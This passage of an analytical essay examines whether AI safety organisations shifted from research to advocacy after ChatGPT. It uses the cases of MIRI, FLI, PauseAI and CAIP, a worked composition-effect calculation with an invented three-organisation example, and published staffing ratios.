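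Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also hard to classify. In 2026 one of its staff, Asya Bergal, argued that many people joining research groups would do more good by founding or joining organisations that build up the field. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, reports her argument. But building up the field can mean training more researchers, and one employee's argument doesn't show that the funder has changed where it sends its money. A yearly breakdown of its AI grants by type of work would be much better evidence.

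### Organisations that started as advocates

Some of the best-known AI safety organisations in 2023 were only months old. PauseAI formed that year to campaign for a pause. Its US branch later had more than 15 local groups and lobbied for a global treaty against building AGI until people know how to control it. PauseAI had never done research, so its campaigning could not have been a pivot away from it.

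The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), also founded in 2023, lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. It drafted a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to get a licence and have their systems evaluated by independent auditors. It reported holding 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It closed in 2025 because it had run out of money, and people who knew it disagree about why that happened. It had hired too quickly and lost two early team members over its direction, but its supporters also thought that funders demanded more of advocates than of researchers. CeSIA's head considered its strategy sound and suspected that new research groups find it easier to raise money.

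The Center for AI Safety is harder to classify. Since soon after its founding in 2022, it has combined technical research with public work such as the extinction statement of May 2023. It would be wrong to count all of its work as either research or advocacy.

A new organisation can employ people who have switched from research to advocacy. In the discussion below *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, its author reports that "more and more people with technical backgrounds" are moving to advocacy groups. If an alignment researcher leaves a laboratory to join a lobby group, the researcher has changed purpose but neither organisation has. MIRI did change its purpose, while theorists who lost their posts there planned to continue their research elsewhere. If they found funding, MIRI's research shrank by more than the field's did.

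### How a field can change when its members do not

A whole field can look as if it has pivoted even when no organisation in it has changed its behaviour, because the field's average can change when some organisations grow or shrink, or new ones join. This is called a composition effect, and simple arithmetic can separate it from real changes of direction.

Call the field's advocacy share *S*, the part of its total spending that goes on advocacy. Each organisation *i* has a share *wᵢ* of the field's spending and spends a fraction *sᵢ* of its own money on advocacy. Then:

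S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

The change in *S* between two dates has two parts:

ΔS = Σ w̄ᵢΔsᵢ + Σ s̄ᵢΔwᵢ

A bar means the average of the earlier and later values, and Δ means the later value minus the earlier one. The first sum measures changes in how organisations divide their money. The second measures composition, meaning changes in each organisation's share of the field's spending. A new organisation has no earlier advocacy share, so the calculation uses its later share for both dates, and its whole effect counts as composition.

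Here is an invented example with three organisations. A already does mostly advocacy and triples its spending. B does mostly research, keeps the same budget and moves some of it to advocacy. C is a new campaign group.

| Organisation | Spending | Share of field, w | Advocacy share, s | Organisations changing (points) | Composition (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 → 30 | 33.3% → 50% | 60% → 70% | 4.2 | 10.8 |
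| B | 20 → 20 | 66.7% → 33.3% | 5% → 25% | 10.0 | −5.0 |
| C | 0 → 10 | 0% → 16.7% | 100% | 0 | 16.7 |
| Whole field | 30 → 60 | 100% | 23.3% → 60% | 14.2 | 22.5 |

A's share of the field averages 41.7%, and its advocacy share rises by 10 percentage points, which contributes 4.2 points to the rise in the field's advocacy share. A's advocacy share averages 65%, and its share of the field rises by 16.7 points, which contributes another 10.8. The field's advocacy share rises by 36.7 points in total, and about three fifths of that comes from changes in the field's composition.

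In this example, no organisation changes what it mainly does, but advocacy's share of the field's spending rises from less than a quarter to well over half. A was mostly an advocate at the start, B still spends three quarters of its money on other things, and C is new. Someone who looked only at the field's total would see a dramatic pivot.

The composition figures in such a calculation make sense only when added together. B's −5.0 does not mean that its shrinking share of the field reduced advocacy, because money spent by A and C took its place. The result also depends on treating C as a newcomer. If someone treated it as a former research group, with an earlier advocacy share of zero, the two totals would swap, giving 22.5 points for organisations changing and 14.2 for composition, which would reverse the conclusion.

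Among real organisations, FLI most resembles A in its spending, and PauseAI and CAIP resemble C. MIRI started from a position like B's but went further by putting policy and communications first. Changes in the field's composition can also reduce advocacy, as CAIP's closure did without anyone deciding that advocacy was a bad idea.

The formula measures only money. If an organisation switched from asking for research grants to asking for a ban, at the same cost, *S* would not change. FLI's most important change in 2023 was of this kind, so a large composition effect would not show that the field's demands had stayed the same.

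### What the staffing figures can show

Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to calculate *S* before and after ChatGPT. The best-known number is about 3.6 researchers per advocate, which *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeated in 2026. It comes from a count CAIP published in 2025 of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates.

The essay's summary applies the ratio to "US AI safety", but the count covers only people working on AI governance in the United States. It leaves out technical alignment researchers, so the ratio for AI safety as a whole must be considerably higher. Advocates make up about 22% of the people counted.

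CAIP based its count on job titles and public profiles, so the line between researchers and advocates is uncertain. If every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, the ratio of researchers to advocates would fall to about 2.4. The count also left out CAIP's own ten staff, and counting them all as advocates would have made the ratio about 3.1. Some organisations are also hard to identify. CeSIA's head says that nearly all the think tanks whose members talk to him freely about extreme risks are vague about them in public. Both CAIP and CeSIA wanted more money for advocacy, so they had a reason to emphasise how little there was, though CAIP's count may still be roughly right.

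Estimates based on funding are even less certain. Rough figures from 2025 put direct advocacy at 1% to 15% of all AI safety funding. The range is wide partly because funders do not publish every grant.

A single ratio cannot show a pivot. A field with 3.6 researchers per advocate would have turned sharply towards advocacy if it had ten per advocate in 2021, but slightly away from it if it had three. The ratio does show that most people working on US AI governance had not become campaigners by 2025.

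Attitudes in AI safety may have shifted towards policy more than staffing has. AI safety leaders who answered a survey at a February 2026 meeting on extreme risks ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. If the staffing ratio was still near 3.6, many of them wanted a change that their field had not yet made. However, attendees may be more interested in policy than their colleagues are.

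The evidence on new organisations is more suggestive. According to CeSIA's head, who cites a 2025 survey of the field by the writer Stephen McAleese, there are about 45 non-technical AI safety organisations with some 500 people, and most of the organisations were founded in the previous five years. If so, new organisations must explain much of the growth in policy work. But that period began in 2020, so some of them are older than ChatGPT, and many non-technical organisations do research rather than advocacy. The figure supports a large composition effect but doesn't measure it.

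### What FLI's record can refute

FLI had campaigned and lobbied for years before ChatGPT, and this one case is enough to show that not every prominent advocate of 2023 was a convert from research. Few people would claim that all of them were, but it is easy to assume something like it when an organisation first comes to public attention. Anyone who first heard of FLI in March 2023 could have mistaken it for a new campaigner.

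FLI is an exception to the more plausible version of the pivot narrative, that many organisations, or the field on average, turned from research to advocacy, but it does not refute it. One organisation out of dozens cannot settle a claim about an average. MIRI, for example, did move from research to advocacy, regardless of what FLI did.

FLI is also not typical of AI safety organisations. It did outreach from the start, whereas MIRI spent most of the years from 2013 to 2020 on technical research. The contributions FLI received in 2021 were more than 80 times MIRI's highest annual spending between 2019 and 2023. Most organisations had to cut other work if they wanted to campaign, but FLI could pay for both.

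FLI's wealth would distort a spending-based measure of the field's shift towards advocacy. FLI spent about 70 times as much as MIRI in 2022, but most of that was transfers to related bodies. Counting those transfers as ordinary spending would make advocacy's share look tiny in 2022 and much larger in 2023, even if no organisation had changed what it did. Anyone measuring the shift would have to exclude the transfers.

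Comparing FLI with MIRI can show how organisations change, but not how many did, because the two attract attention for opposite reasons. People study FLI because of its letter, and an organisation with years of practice at collecting signatures was more likely to produce a famous one, so choosing FLI favours finding continuity. MIRI attracts study because it announced a change, which favours finding a pivot. A fairer test would include every AI safety organisation that existed in 2021, even the obscure ones and those that later closed, and use archived staff lists to compare their researchers and advocates in 2021 and 2025.
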